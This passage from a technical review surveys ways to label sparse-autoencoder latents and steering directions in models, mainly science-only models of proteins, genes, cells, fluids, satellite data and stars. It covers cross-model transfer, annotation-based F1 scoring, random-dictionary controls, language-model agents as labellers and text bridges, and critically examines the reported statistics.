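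One latent from GPT-2 small increased a later head's attention to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. When moved to GPT-2 medium, the latent did the same to one head but also reduced another head's attention to that token. A label describing the latent's role in GPT-2 small would be true but incomplete in GPT-2 medium.

### Steering a large model with a small one's vectors

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data have linearly related activations. To test this, they fitted a map on ten million tokens and used it to move steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. They then compared the effects of the moved vectors and the 9B model's own vectors on its answers to multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as a willingness to work in secret. They scored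 each question by the difference between the logits of the two answers.

The scores under the two kinds of vector were highly correlated for most tasks. But the same model was tested on the same questions both times, so the scores would be strongly correlated even if neither vector had any effect. The average squared difference between the scores was also small, but this is hard to interpret without the same figure for the unsteered model.

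Bello and colleagues also added the map's offset to each moved vector, although the offset should cancel. This gives every moved vector a common component unrelated to the intended behaviour. Steering with the offset alone would have shown how much it contributed.

In a smaller demonstration, they chose latents of the 2B model for capital letters, dogs and French, and moved them into the 9B model in two ways. Mapping the latents directly to the larger model's activations steered it more effectively than mapping the smaller model's activations. In one example, steering turned a passage about a new religion into one about a dog-catcher. These results are good evidence that some directions keep their effect when moved between models, but they cover only three concepts.

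Bello and colleagues' evidence from dictionaries is much weaker. They took the published decoders for the two Gemma models, each with 16,384 latents, and used linear regression to predict the smaller model's decoder from the larger one's. The remaining error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices, and they conclude that the two dictionaries are close to linearly related. However, the regression pairs latents by index, which is arbitrary in separately trained dictionaries.

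The error is also close to what unrelated dictionaries would give. If every direction has length one, the smaller model's decoder has a total length of √16,384, or 128. Regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would by chance explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of its squared length. That leaves an error of 128 × √0.78, or about 113. The random matrices may have had larger errors only because their entries were larger.

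### Borrowing a labelled dictionary

*Atlas-Alignment* comes closest to the task of naming an unlabelled model's features. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, used an existing dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, whose latents already had automated labels, to interpret GPT-2 and models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The method has four steps:

1. Run 500,000 passages through both models. For each passage, record the highest activation of every latent in the dictionary and of every neuron in the unlabelled model.
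2. Fit an orthogonal map between the two sets of activations.
3. Choose one or more labelled latents, such as one for chess, and use the map to score how closely each neuron corresponds to them.
4. Inspect the neurons with the highest scores, or add the list of scores to the model's activations as a steering vector.

Taking the highest activation in each passage avoids having to align tokens. It also discards the position at which a latent fired.

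Puri and colleagues first tested whether a latent and its translation picked out the same passages, and found that the match was much better than chance but far from exact. For 100 random latents, the average precision, which is higher when the right passages are ranked nearer the top, was 0.36–0.49 across models and layers, compared with 0.046 for chance.

A second test used 454 Llama neurons that already had reliable descriptions. The researchers generated text about each neuron's concept, recorded which dictionary latents fired on it, and translated those latents into a ranking of neurons. The correct neuron nearly always came first, with an average 1/rank of 0.97. But the reported chance level of 0.015 is what one would expect with 454 candidates, so each neuron apparently competed only with the others in the test, not with the thousands in its layer. The test also left out neurons without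 reliable descriptions, which are the ones an auditor would find hardest to name.

Ordinary linear regression scored only 0.03 on this test. It had done well when fitted on 10,000 passages and got worse with more data, which suggests a problem with the fitting procedure. An auditor using regression could wrongly conclude that the models had almost nothing in common.

The method also steered models towards concepts from the dictionary. Puri and colleagues measured how much of the gap each vector closed between the usual share of outputs about a concept and 100%. The translated vectors closed 24% of the gap in GPT-2 and 25% in Qwen, compared with less than 2% for random directions. In Llama they closed 27–55% at single layers and 85% when applied at several layers at once.

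Even when a latent's match in another model is related to it, the original label may not fit. The researchers translated a latent labelled "Dream-related phenomena and vivid experiences" into three versions of Llama. In one version, the example passage for the best-matching neuron described someone falling asleep on a plane and waking as it landed. Judging by that passage, "sleep" might be a better label for the neuron than "dreams".

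### From words to images

All these studies moved directions between language models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved them between language models and models that process images. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that gives each word a direction at a chosen layer. It is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to output that word, at the same position or later. If u is the vector that scores the word at the output, and J is the average effect of small changes at the chosen layer on the final layer, the word's direction is

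v = Jᵀu

For an image classifier, u is the vector that scores a category, so each direction has a name. The researchers could therefore pair "elephant" in one model with "elephant" in another without shared inputs. They fitted a rotation on some of these pairs and tested it on other words. Their controls were random directions and rotations fitted on shuffled pairs.

The first tests used pairs of language models from different families. Each rotation was fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and should raise its likelihood more than that of "carburetor". Across about 2,500 other words, such side effects of a rotated vector had a rank correlation of 0.72–0.78 with those of the target model's own vector. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78–0.85, and shuffled rotations had no positive correlation.

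They then moved directions from language models into three kinds of image model, and from image classifiers back into language models:

| Test | Rotated vector | Target's own vector | Shuffled rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object in the steered half of a photo | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 89% | at most 0.2% |
| Image classifiers: rise in the category's score | 3.10 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
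| Language models: rise in the category name's score | 3.11 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

Qwen3-VL answers questions about images. In the first test, the researchers gave it two dog photos side by side and added the difference between two word vectors, such as "elephant" minus "dog", to one half. The model usually named the new object for that half only. SDXL generates images from text, and the researchers applied the rotated vectors to its representation of the prompt.

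Both models learned from images paired with text, so they don't show what happens without such pairs. Word statistics account for part of the result. When the researchers steered whole photos in Qwen3-VL, rotated versions of simple word vectors, built from how often words occur together, succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 87% for vectors from language models.

The 19 image classifiers are a better test because they were trained on photographs and category numbers, without any text. The researchers fitted each rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others, leaving out close relatives of the test categories. Transfer worked on average in both directions for all 437 pairs of models, but the transferred vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. An unrestricted linear map reached only 23–27%, so the rotation captured most of the effect that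 any linear map could transfer.

Much of the effect was also not specific to the intended category. About two-thirds of the rise in a category's score was shared by its closest relatives in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The intended category gained more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Earlier comparisons of whole representations found the same pattern, with vision and language models agreeing more on broad categories than on the distinctions within them.

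The classifiers' training also relied on human concepts, because people had chosen the 1,000 categories and sorted the photographs into them, even though the models received only numbers. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are closer to a science-only model because they learned from images without category labels. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to each and compared the Jacobian-lens directions with those of language models. The match was weaker (0.140) than when they randomised the image models' own layers (0.174). Ordinary activations from the same models did align with language models (0.215). So the shared effects on outputs may depend on training with human categories, even if some of the shared geometry doesn't.

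### What this means for scientific models

None of these five studies moved a direction into or out of a model of proteins, genomes, molecules or physical systems. Stepurko and Laulainen's experiment with two interatomic potentials is some evidence of transfer within one field, because a linear predictor trained on one model kept most of its accuracy on the other. But the experiment tested reading a property, not steering, and didn't involve a language model, so it doesn't show that a name learned from text would be correct in a scientific model.

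Each method would face a different obstacle if used between ESM-2 and a language model. Chen and colleagues' maps need shared inputs, and *Atlas-Alignment* would need proteins paired with written descriptions. The Jacobian lens needs outputs with names. ESM-2's outputs are mostly amino acids, and a rotation fitted on the 20 standard ones would cover at most 19 of the small ESM-2 model's 320 dimensions. The fit would not constrain the rotation in most of the space where a concept like zinc binding might be.

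Two protein models would be easier to connect, and biologists' annotations could be used to check the results. A researcher could fit maps between ESM-2 and ESM-C on the same sequences, then move one of the latents that Simon and Zou found for periodic glycines in collagen-like proteins. The researcher could use the probe rule to test whether the latent still detects those glycines in ESM-C, and the steering rule to test whether increasing it at one glycine still makes another glycine more likely three positions later.

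## Labelling scientific models with expert annotations

Biologists' annotations can supply labels without a reference model. Swiss-Prot, for example, records where zinc fingers, binding sites and hundreds of other concepts occur in protein sequences. A researcher can run a protein model on those sequences, note where each latent activates, and look for a concept whose annotations cover the same positions.

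### Scoring a match

Suppose a latent fires on 120 residues (individual amino acids in a protein) in a set of test proteins, and 90 of them lie inside annotated zinc fingers, small domains that hold a zinc ion. Its precision is 90/120, or 0.75. If the test proteins contain 50 annotated zinc fingers and the latent fires at least once in 45 of them, its recall is 0.9. The F1 score combines the two:

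F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82

This version of F1 counts residues for precision but whole domains for recall. Simon and Zou mixed the two because latents tend to be more specific than annotations. If each zinc finger had 25 residues, the 50 domains would contain 1,250, and recall counted by residue would be 90/1,250, or 0.07. One of their latents fired on just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, whose annotated domains are hundreds of residues long. It never fired outside those domains, but it covered only 1.1% of their residues. Counting by domain raised its recall to 1.

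The drawback is that a latent can get a high score with a label that is too broad. "Tyrosine recombinase domain" correctly describes where that latent fires, but doesn't explain why it fires at those two positions. Labels can also be too narrow. Three latents all matched the beta barrel (a tube-shaped fold) of one family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the highest-scoring one was specific to that family, and the other two fired on beta barrels more generally. All three passed Simon and Zou's threshold of 0.5. With perfect recall, a latent can reach that threshold even if almost two-thirds of the residues it fires on lie outside the annotated domains.

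### From small protein models to larger ones

Simon and Zou compared the 10,240 latents in each layer of the small ESM-2 with 433 concepts, over four million pairs per layer. To avoid counting matches that arose by chance, they required an F1 score above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Fewer than 20% of latents across the layers got a label this way.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also trained dictionaries on ESM-2, and found that it represents a protein with both generic latents and latents specific to a protein family. They trained linear probes on the latents to predict properties of whole proteins, such as heat resistance and location in the cell, and examined the latents that the probes relied on. Some corresponded to sequence patterns that biologists already connected with the property. Others had no known function,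 and the researchers could only suggest a role for them. Knowing that a latent helps to predict heat resistance narrows down what it might represent, but doesn't identify the specific concept.

Larger models have latents for more of the known concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) applied the F1 method to the small ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, and a version with 3 billion. Both models had dictionaries of 20,480 latents, so the number of latents doesn't explain the difference in coverage. The ranges in the table are for two types of dictionary.

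| Type of concept | Concepts tested | Matched in the 3B model | Matched in the 8M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193–195 | 50–72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19–20 | 10–13 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| All types | 476 | 233 | 72–95 |

Simon and Zou had matched up to 143 concepts in the same 8M model, so the count also depends on the dictionary and the list of concepts. Parsan and colleagues caution that their results may be sensitive to the seed. Nearly all the gain from the larger model came from domains, while most short motifs still had no match. The 3B dictionaries contained at most 2,677 matching latent-concept pairs, so at least 87% of their latents matched no concept.

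Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* includes the descriptions that language-model agents wrote for ESMC's 16,384 latents in the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. According to Hu and colleagues, 3,096 of the descriptions concern structural motifs, 2,984 sites that bind other molecules, and 1,189 catalysis. These counts measure coverage differently from the F1 counts, because an agent can describe a latent even when no annotation fits it well.

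Hu and colleagues used the ESMC latents to predict which of 161 classes an enzyme belongs to. Given only a list of each protein's 64 most active latents, a linear classifier was right 79% of the time. A classifier that used runs of three amino acids reached 57%, and BLASTp, a standard tool that searches for similar known sequences, reached 80%. The latents therefore carry information about enzymes, but this result does not test their descriptions, which the classifier did not use. The most informative latents provide better evidence that the descriptions are accurate. For hydrolases, which use water to break chemical bonds, the top latent's description named the arrangement of catalytic residues typical of many such enzymes. But Hu and colleagues examined only six latents for each of seven broad enzyme classes, a tiny part of the dictionary.

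### Labels from measured shapes

Annotations don't have to come from a curator. In August 2026, Setlur and colleagues labelled ESM-2's latents using the shape of the protein around each residue:

1. Take the protein's predicted structure from AlphaFold and cut out a window of 21 residues centred on each residue.
2. Describe the window with 44 numbers, including how sharply the chain bends and twists, how many other parts of the protein it touches, and its rough mix of amino acids.
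3. For each latent, train a classifier to predict from these numbers where the latent fires.
4. Compare the classifier's score with the scores it gets when the firing positions within each protein are random.

In the fourth layer, geometry predicted firing better than chance for 93% of latents. The score for these predictions summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect prediction. Because latents fire on only about 1% of residues, a random guess would score about 0.01, which is easy to beat. Of the latents whose firing geometry had predicted better than chance, 82% scored below 0.3 on new proteins, and only 6%, or roughly 570, scored above 0.6. For most latents, geometry therefore gives some information about when they fire, but not enough to label them.

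Geometry helps split labels that are too broad. Four latents in the fourth layer share the database label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but in one protein they fire on different parts of that domain, including separate stretches of helix and the connections between helices. Geometry could distinguish 78% of the fourth-layer latents that shared a label with others.

Protein shape also provides labels where databases have none. The researchers ran ESM-2 on 50,000 families of proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. In about 16% of the families, a classifier trained on Swiss-Prot proteins could predict well when a particular latent in the sixth layer would fire, for at least one such latent. An auditor could then describe that latent as marking, for example, a twisted sheet with a tight turn, even if no biologist had studied those proteins.

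Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be partly circular, since AlphaFold is a neural network that learned from protein sequences. They repeated the analysis on a small set of structures determined by experiment. People chose the 44 measurements, so a latent for a property that none of the measurements captures would remain unlabelled.

### What a random dictionary can match

With thousands of latents and thousands of concepts, some will match by chance. *RumiFold* measured how many, using 562 concepts that apply to residues and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. In the trained dictionary, 13.7% of latents passed its labelling rule, compared with 1.1% in an untrained one. Roughly one label in twelve could therefore be a match that random directions would also produce.

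RumiFold is an adapted chat model, so it isn't science-only. But it receives its proteins from ESMC, which is, and the researchers trained a dictionary on that input too. There 21.3% of latents got a label, more than in RumiFold itself. Yet RumiFold's dictionary had latents for more of the concepts:

| Dictionary trained on | Latents labelled | Domains and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites covered (of 141) | Active sites covered (of 69) |
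|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC's output | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

Many of ESMC's labelled latents detect protein families, so a dictionary can have more labelled latents and still cover fewer concepts. The share of labelled latents is therefore a poor measure of how much an auditor can recognise in a model.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a dictionary with random directions matched known concepts in satellite data as well as a trained one. They studied AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. They compared dictionaries of 1,024 latents with maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as cropland and water. In one trained dictionary, 136 of the 672 latents in use matched at least one group. When they fixed the dictionary's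 directions at random and trained only the encoder, 234 of 974 latents matched. Training the directions mainly improved the reconstruction, cutting the unexplained variance from 22% to about 3%.

The scoring rule partly explains the low number of matches. Benson and colleagues counted a match when a latent separated a class from everything else with a score of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. If a latent has the same strength wherever it fires, and fires on a share p of the pixels in a class and a share q of the other pixels, its score is 0.5 + (p − q)/2, so p − q must be at least 0.3 for a match. A latent that perfectly marked one type of forest, covering 10% of all forest, would score only 0.55 for the forest class and would not count as a match. Simon and Zou avoided a similar problem by counting recall per domain, but a land-cover map has no ready-made equivalent of a domain.

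AlphaEarth also learned partly from text and existing maps, so it is a weaker example of a science-only model. Tessera, which learned only from satellite measurements, gave broadly similar results.

Randomising the dictionary tests something different from randomising the model. Simon and Zou tested whether a label depends on what the model has learned by scrambling ESM-2's weights. A random dictionary attached to a trained model still receives the trained activations, so its matches can reflect real knowledge in the model. Such matches show only that the dictionary's learned directions weren't needed to find that knowledge. An auditor would want a labelled latent to do better than both controls before treating it as one of the model's features.

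### Genomes and cells

Evo2's developers trained a dictionary on one version of their DNA model. They found latents for exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep when they process its RNA copy), introns (the parts they cut out), and viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. The viral latent also fired on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of mostly viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. Those firings would count as errors in an F1 score against annotations of embedded viruses, although they suggest that the annotation was too narrow and "viral DNA" would be a better label.

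For models of single cells, the annotations describe genes. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* took the 20 genes that most activated each latent in Geneformer and scGPT, and tested whether they included more members of any known pathway, process or group of interacting genes than expected by chance. Using five databases, it labelled 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 latents and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527.

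These percentages come from a more lenient test than an F1 threshold, so they look high next to the protein results. Suppose a pathway contains 100 of 20,000 genes. On average, 0.1 of them would appear among a latent's top 20 genes by chance, so finding five would be very strong evidence of a connection. But the pathway's name would describe only a quarter of those 20 genes.

The study then tested whether Geneformer's latents represent how genes control one another. Transcription factors are proteins that increase or decrease the activity of other genes, and the TRRUST database lists many of their targets. The study used data from cells in which researchers had suppressed a single gene, which was either one of 48 transcription factors or one of 52 other genes. If Geneformer had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, suppressing that factor should change the latents associated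 with its targets.

Suppressing a gene changed the response of at least one Geneformer latent in 92 of 100 cases. But the responding latents matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. The cells all came from one type of leukaemia, so the study trained new dictionaries on a wider range of tissues. The best result was 5 of 48, with none of the original three among them, as one might expect if most of the matches were luck. The study concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the dictionary.

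The test may have been too insensitive to fully support that conclusion. On average, only 2.5 latents responded to each suppressed gene, the study had 20 cells per gene, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about labels in this field, because genes that share a regulator tend to be active together, and a model can learn this pattern without learning what controls them. A latent whose top genes are the known targets of a transcription factor might be labelled with the factor's name, although nothing in Geneformer represents the factor's control over them.

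### Physics without a catalogue

Fluid dynamics has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, but researchers can use its equations to calculate reference quantities at every point in a simulation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald took this approach in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics* with Walrus, a model that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials change over time. Their dictionary for one layer had more than 20,000 latents, so they chose which to examine by ranking them using enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling. They studied a simple case in which layers of fluid slide past each other.

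When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald changed the simulation's parameters, some groups of latents intermittently kept similar roles, but the pattern didn't closely match the standard ways of breaking down a flow. Walrus may predict flows using a method that physicists don't use. The dictionary could also have split up a familiar quantity in an unfamiliar way, and they mention the limits of using a single layer and a sparse autoencoder. Ranking by enstrophy also favours latents related to swirling, so latents for other familiar quantities may have gone unexamined.

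The researchers could link some latents to Walrus's mistakes without naming them. Walrus sometimes makes structures in the fluid too spread out or too concentrated, and some of these errors coincided with changes in which latents were active. An auditor could use a label like "active when Walrus blurs the flow" without knowing what the latent represents physically.

Benson and colleagues cite similar dictionaries for weather and climate models. Researchers in those fields can also calculate physical quantities at every location, so they could use the same kind of labels.

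### Labels and use

All these labels record where a latent fires, but they don't show whether the model uses it. Older work on protein models had the same problem. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strongest attention in some heads connects residues that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review adds that this doesn't prove the model relies on structure for its predictions.

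A better test of a label is to change the latent and watch the output. In Geneformer, the single-cell study switched off 50 well-annotated latents, one at a time. The median effect on genes in the latent's annotation was 2.36 times the effect on other genes, and for one latent the ratio was 114. Many of the labels therefore describe what a latent does as well as when it fires. The same experiment on scGPT found no larger effect on the annotated genes, but this is weak evidence that the models differ. The real gene activities were no longer available, so the study set them all to 1, and scGPT's input was therefore meaningless.

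For protein models, researchers have run similar tests on a few latents. Parsan and colleagues chose a latent that tracked how strongly residues repel water. They reduced it in the activations that feed ESMFold, a model that predicts protein structures, while leaving the protein's sequence unchanged. In the predicted structure of myoglobin, the surface exposed to water grew by 31.5%, which fits the label. The test covered only one latent and one protein, and they note that a simpler method might have had the same effect. Setlur and colleagues gradually removed a latent linked through geometry to contacts between distant parts of the chain, and ESM-2's predicted contacts shifted in proportion.

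*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) tested groups of labels by using them as design targets. Disordered regions are parts of proteins without a fixed fold, and some help determine where in the cell a protein gathers. The researchers found the 30 latents most characteristic of proteins from each cell compartment, then trained a generator to produce sequences that activate them. A separate model, ProtGPS, scored how likely the new sequences were to end up in the right place:

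| Target | Before training | Trained on 30 random latents | Trained on 30 characteristic latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Nuclear pore complex | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Chromosome | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Stress granule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Most of the groups clearly capture something relevant to location, although the attempt for P-bodies failed. The comparison with random latents is slightly unfair, because the generator activated a smaller share of the random ones. ProtGPS is itself a neural network, so the sequences might contain patterns that it associates with a compartment but that have no effect in a cell. The test is also weak evidence for individual labels, since a group of 30 could work even if several of its members were unrelated to the compartment.

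A direction can also influence a model's answers without being essential to them. In RumiFold, researchers calculated a direction for each of several protein functions, such as binding calcium. Adding the direction for binding RNA made RumiFold attribute that function to 76% of the proteins that lacked it, though it also disturbed other parts of the answers. But when the researchers removed a function's direction for proteins that had the function, RumiFold still recognised it 88% of the time. If an auditor found a single latent for a worrying concept, deleting it might therefore not remove the concept from the model.

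### What the databases leave out

Both the dictionaries and the databases cover short motifs poorly. Parsan and colleagues matched only 5 or 6 of 37, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. Identifying a motif by experiment is laborious because it requires locating regions of several proteins that share a function and then aligning them. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) matched latents against more than 20 annotation sources instead of one. Using more sources can fill gaps in a single database, but only with annotations that someone has already recorded.

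Gaps in a database also lower the scores of latents that do have the right label, because the F1 method treats every unannotated residue as a place where the concept is absent. Suppose the latent in the zinc finger example fired on 30 residues outside annotated zinc fingers, but 20 of these were in zinc fingers that curators had missed. Its true precision would be 110/120, or 0.92, instead of 0.75. A latent that has found missing annotations can get the same score as one that makes mistakes, but checking by hand can tell them apart, as it did for Simon and Zou's Nudix latent.

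The remaining latents can't be labelled reliably by finding which labelled latents they tend to fire with. In Geneformer, at least 95% of unlabelled latents belonged to a group of latents that tend to fire together and that included labelled ones. But each layer had only 6–12 such groups, which together covered almost every latent. A typical group therefore contained several hundred latents, so being in the same group as a latent for cell division is very weak evidence that a latent has anything to do with cell division. From the 95% figure, the single-cell study concludes only that most unlabelled latents aren't random noise.

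Another option is to build the annotations into the dictionary. Liu, Lei and colleagues propose ProtSAE, which uses known concepts to guide training because ordinary latents often mix several concepts. This should make known concepts easier to find, but it can't label a concept missing from the annotations.

Scientific databases also lack the concepts that would most worry an auditor of a model like STEM AI, but for a different reason. Swiss-Prot's annotations describe proteins, so a latent that responded to the habits of a particular laboratory would match no annotation, or might match whichever protein family that laboratory studies. Blevins and Quigley's work on molecules shows that such information can be present in scientific data. An auditor could look for it by treating authors, laboratories and publication dates as annotations and calculating F1 scores for them, but this would catch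 only the kinds of human influence that someone had thought to list.

### Language-model agents as labellers

Many latents have no good match, and examining them by hand is slow. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found latents that pointed to new candidates for residues that stabilise a protein, but still relied heavily on manual expert analysis to interpret them. The paper suggests that language models could take over some of this work.

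An agent can test and revise its explanations as well as describe the examples it receives. In the procedure that *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes for text models, an agent collects examples that activate a latent, forms a hypothesis, and writes new examples that should and shouldn't activate the latent. The agent then steers with the latent to check its effects, scores the explanation and revises it. *automating interpretability with agents 2* puts the cost at $0.39–1.70 per latent, or about $6,400–28,000 for a dictionary the size of ESMC's. *SAGE* (2026) uses a similar cycle of proposing and testing explanations, and reports that its explanations are much better than those from earlier methods at predicting when latents activate.

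Such experiments suit scientific models well because an agent can change one amino acid at a time and see whether the latent still fires. If a latent stopped firing whenever the agent replaced either of two cysteines, that would be evidence about it that was not in any database.

The words in the label would still come from a model trained on human text. An agent trained on thousands of papers about metal binding may describe an unfamiliar pattern as a metal-binding site because that is the closest concept it learned. It can also write an equally fluent description of a latent that represents nothing. An auditor could check for this by including latents from an untrained dictionary, or by pairing real latents with the wrong examples, and counting how often the agent still gives a confident answer. It would also help to hide the database entries from the agent while it writes a description,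 and use them only to test that description.

Feature descriptions can also be used to make further predictions. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido, the ESMC paper's lead author, says that agents make good predictions about unknown proteins when given descriptions of the active features. He calls such features a possible natural-language bridge between protein models and reasoning models. Wrong descriptions would reach the reasoning model as easily as right ones, so these predictions need laboratory testing before they count as support for the labels.

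A model's written explanation of itself cannot replace these tests. RumiFold can write that a protein binds zinc at a particular cysteine. When researchers erased the stored information about the residues it cited, it still made the same statement 93% of the time. Other parts of the protein's representation may have held the same information, but the citation evidently did not reliably show where RumiFold had found it.

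Labelling a finished model doesn't put human concepts into it, even if every label comes from a language model, but training the model on those labels could. The generator of disordered regions, for example, learned to activate latents that researchers had chosen using human categories of cell compartments. If developers used labels this way to train a science-only model further, human categories would begin to shape a model they had tried to keep free of human data.

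## Labelling by matching to a model trained on human data

An auditor has to run the same items through both models to match latents by when they fire, but a protein model and a language model share no good items. Models of fluids or stars have the same problem. An auditor can try to get around it by writing the scientific data as text, training a bridge between the models on data paired with descriptions, or aligning the two models' activations without paired data.

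Researchers who label image models can usually give both models the same inputs, so their work is a useful example of what matching can do in that case.

### Naming the parts of image models

CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together on captioned images, so they give similar vectors to a photograph and a phrase that describes it. CLIP can therefore act as the reference model for any network that takes images as input.

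CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to label the neurons in another network. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. A researcher runs a set of images through the unlabelled network and records how strongly each neuron responds to each image. CLIP then scores the same images against 20,000 common English words, and each neuron gets the word whose scores best match its responses.

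In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) mapped a network's whole activation space into CLIP's. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts CLIP's vector for a photograph from the network's own. They could then encode a phrase such as "red food" with CLIP's text encoder and find the photographs whose mapped activations were closest to it. They also turned the vectors that three image classifiers use for their categories into short captions. Human judges found that over 92% of the captions described the right category.

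In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) named the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. They trained the autoencoder on CLIP's image activations and gave each latent the word whose text vector had the highest cosine similarity to the latent's direction. Names were more accurate when the similarity was high. But the closest word can still be wrong, and an auditor who saw only the names could easily believe it. When they removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, two latents for bridges were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge respectively.

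CLIP-Dissect and Text-to-Concept worked because CLIP and the model being labelled could both take the same photographs as input. Discover-then-Name did not have to match two models, because its latents came from CLIP itself. All three methods relied on the connection between pictures and words that CLIP had learned from captioned images.

### Writing the data out as text

Much scientific data can be written as text, such as SMILES strings for molecules, rows of letters for proteins and lists of numbers for measurements. An auditor could give this text to a language model and match its latents to the science-only model's in the usual way. Language models' representations of SMILES strings are somewhat similar to those of chemistry models. But the auditor can copy labels only if the latents that people have already labelled also fire on the notation. A latent labelled "alcohol" because it fires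 on articles about ethanol might not fire on CCO, the SMILES string for ethanol. The latents that do fire might have labels like "short runs of capital letters", which are accurate but don't help the auditor.

Kamai, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with the Latents*, tested how well Gemini 3 Pro, a strong language model, reads raw measurements. They gave it a star's spectrum (its brightness at each wavelength) as lists of numbers and as a plot, along with about 40,000 tokens of guidance on analysing spectra. Gemini's median error in estimating stellar temperature was 358 K, about 6% of the Sun's surface temperature, compared with 36 K for a network trained on spectra. If Gemini has a feature for stellar temperature, its activation on these inputs apparently tracks the actual temperature only loosely. The test covered just 50 stars, and newer models may do better.

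Developers can also teach a language model the notation, as Cell2Sentence does with lists of genes. But the extra training may change the features people had named, and any features it adds for reading cells would lack names, like those in a science-only model.

### Training a bridge on pairs

Kamai and colleagues' main experiment was a bridge called the Latent Interpreter, which they built as follows:

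1. A network trained on about 5 million spectra turns each star's spectrum into 2,048 numbers.
2. A small adapter network converts these numbers into eight vectors of the kind a language model uses for tokens.
3. Another language model writes questions and short answers about 40,000 stars, based on their catalogued temperature, surface gravity and metal content. Most of these examples go into training.
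4. The researchers train the adapter until the language model can answer the questions, then freeze it and lightly fine-tune the language model.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median temperature error was 26.5 K, slightly lower than the spectral network's own error. The bridge could also combine the spectrum with other knowledge. Given a star's radius, the largest version estimated its mass with a median error of 0.38 solar masses, but it named the star's spectral type correctly only 47.5% of the time.

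The researchers then swapped in a second spectral network, which had learned from the same data and predicted the stellar properties about as well. In the first network, about 60% of the 2,048 numbers were practically zero. The second network's numbers were dense, and the bridge worked much less well:

| Typical error | Sparse inputs | Dense inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 26.5 K | 161.9 K |
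| Surface gravity (log units) | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Metal content (log units) | 0.03 | 0.25 |

This might mean that sparse activations are easier to put into words, which would help auditors who use sparse autoencoders. But the two networks also had different architectures, and Kamai and colleagues caution that this could explain the gap. A cleaner test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on the dense network and connect its latents to the same language model.

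The Latent Interpreter describes stars, so to label a latent, an auditor could increase it and see how the description changes. Kamai and colleagues did this with directions for known concepts. When they moved a red giant's activations towards those of dwarf stars, the description changed to that of a Sun-like star. The new description also wrongly said that the star's high metal content indicated old age; older stars tend to contain less metal. An auditor therefore can't assume that everything in the description comes from the spectral network.

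The bridge also learned its vocabulary from answers about three catalogued properties, which the spectral network had been trained to predict. If the network had a latent for dust between the star and the telescope, the bridge might describe it as a lower temperature, since both make starlight redder. RumiFold, which connects ESMC to a chat model, has a similar weakness. Its written explanations barely changed when researchers erased the information the explanations cited.

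### How many pairs a bridge needs

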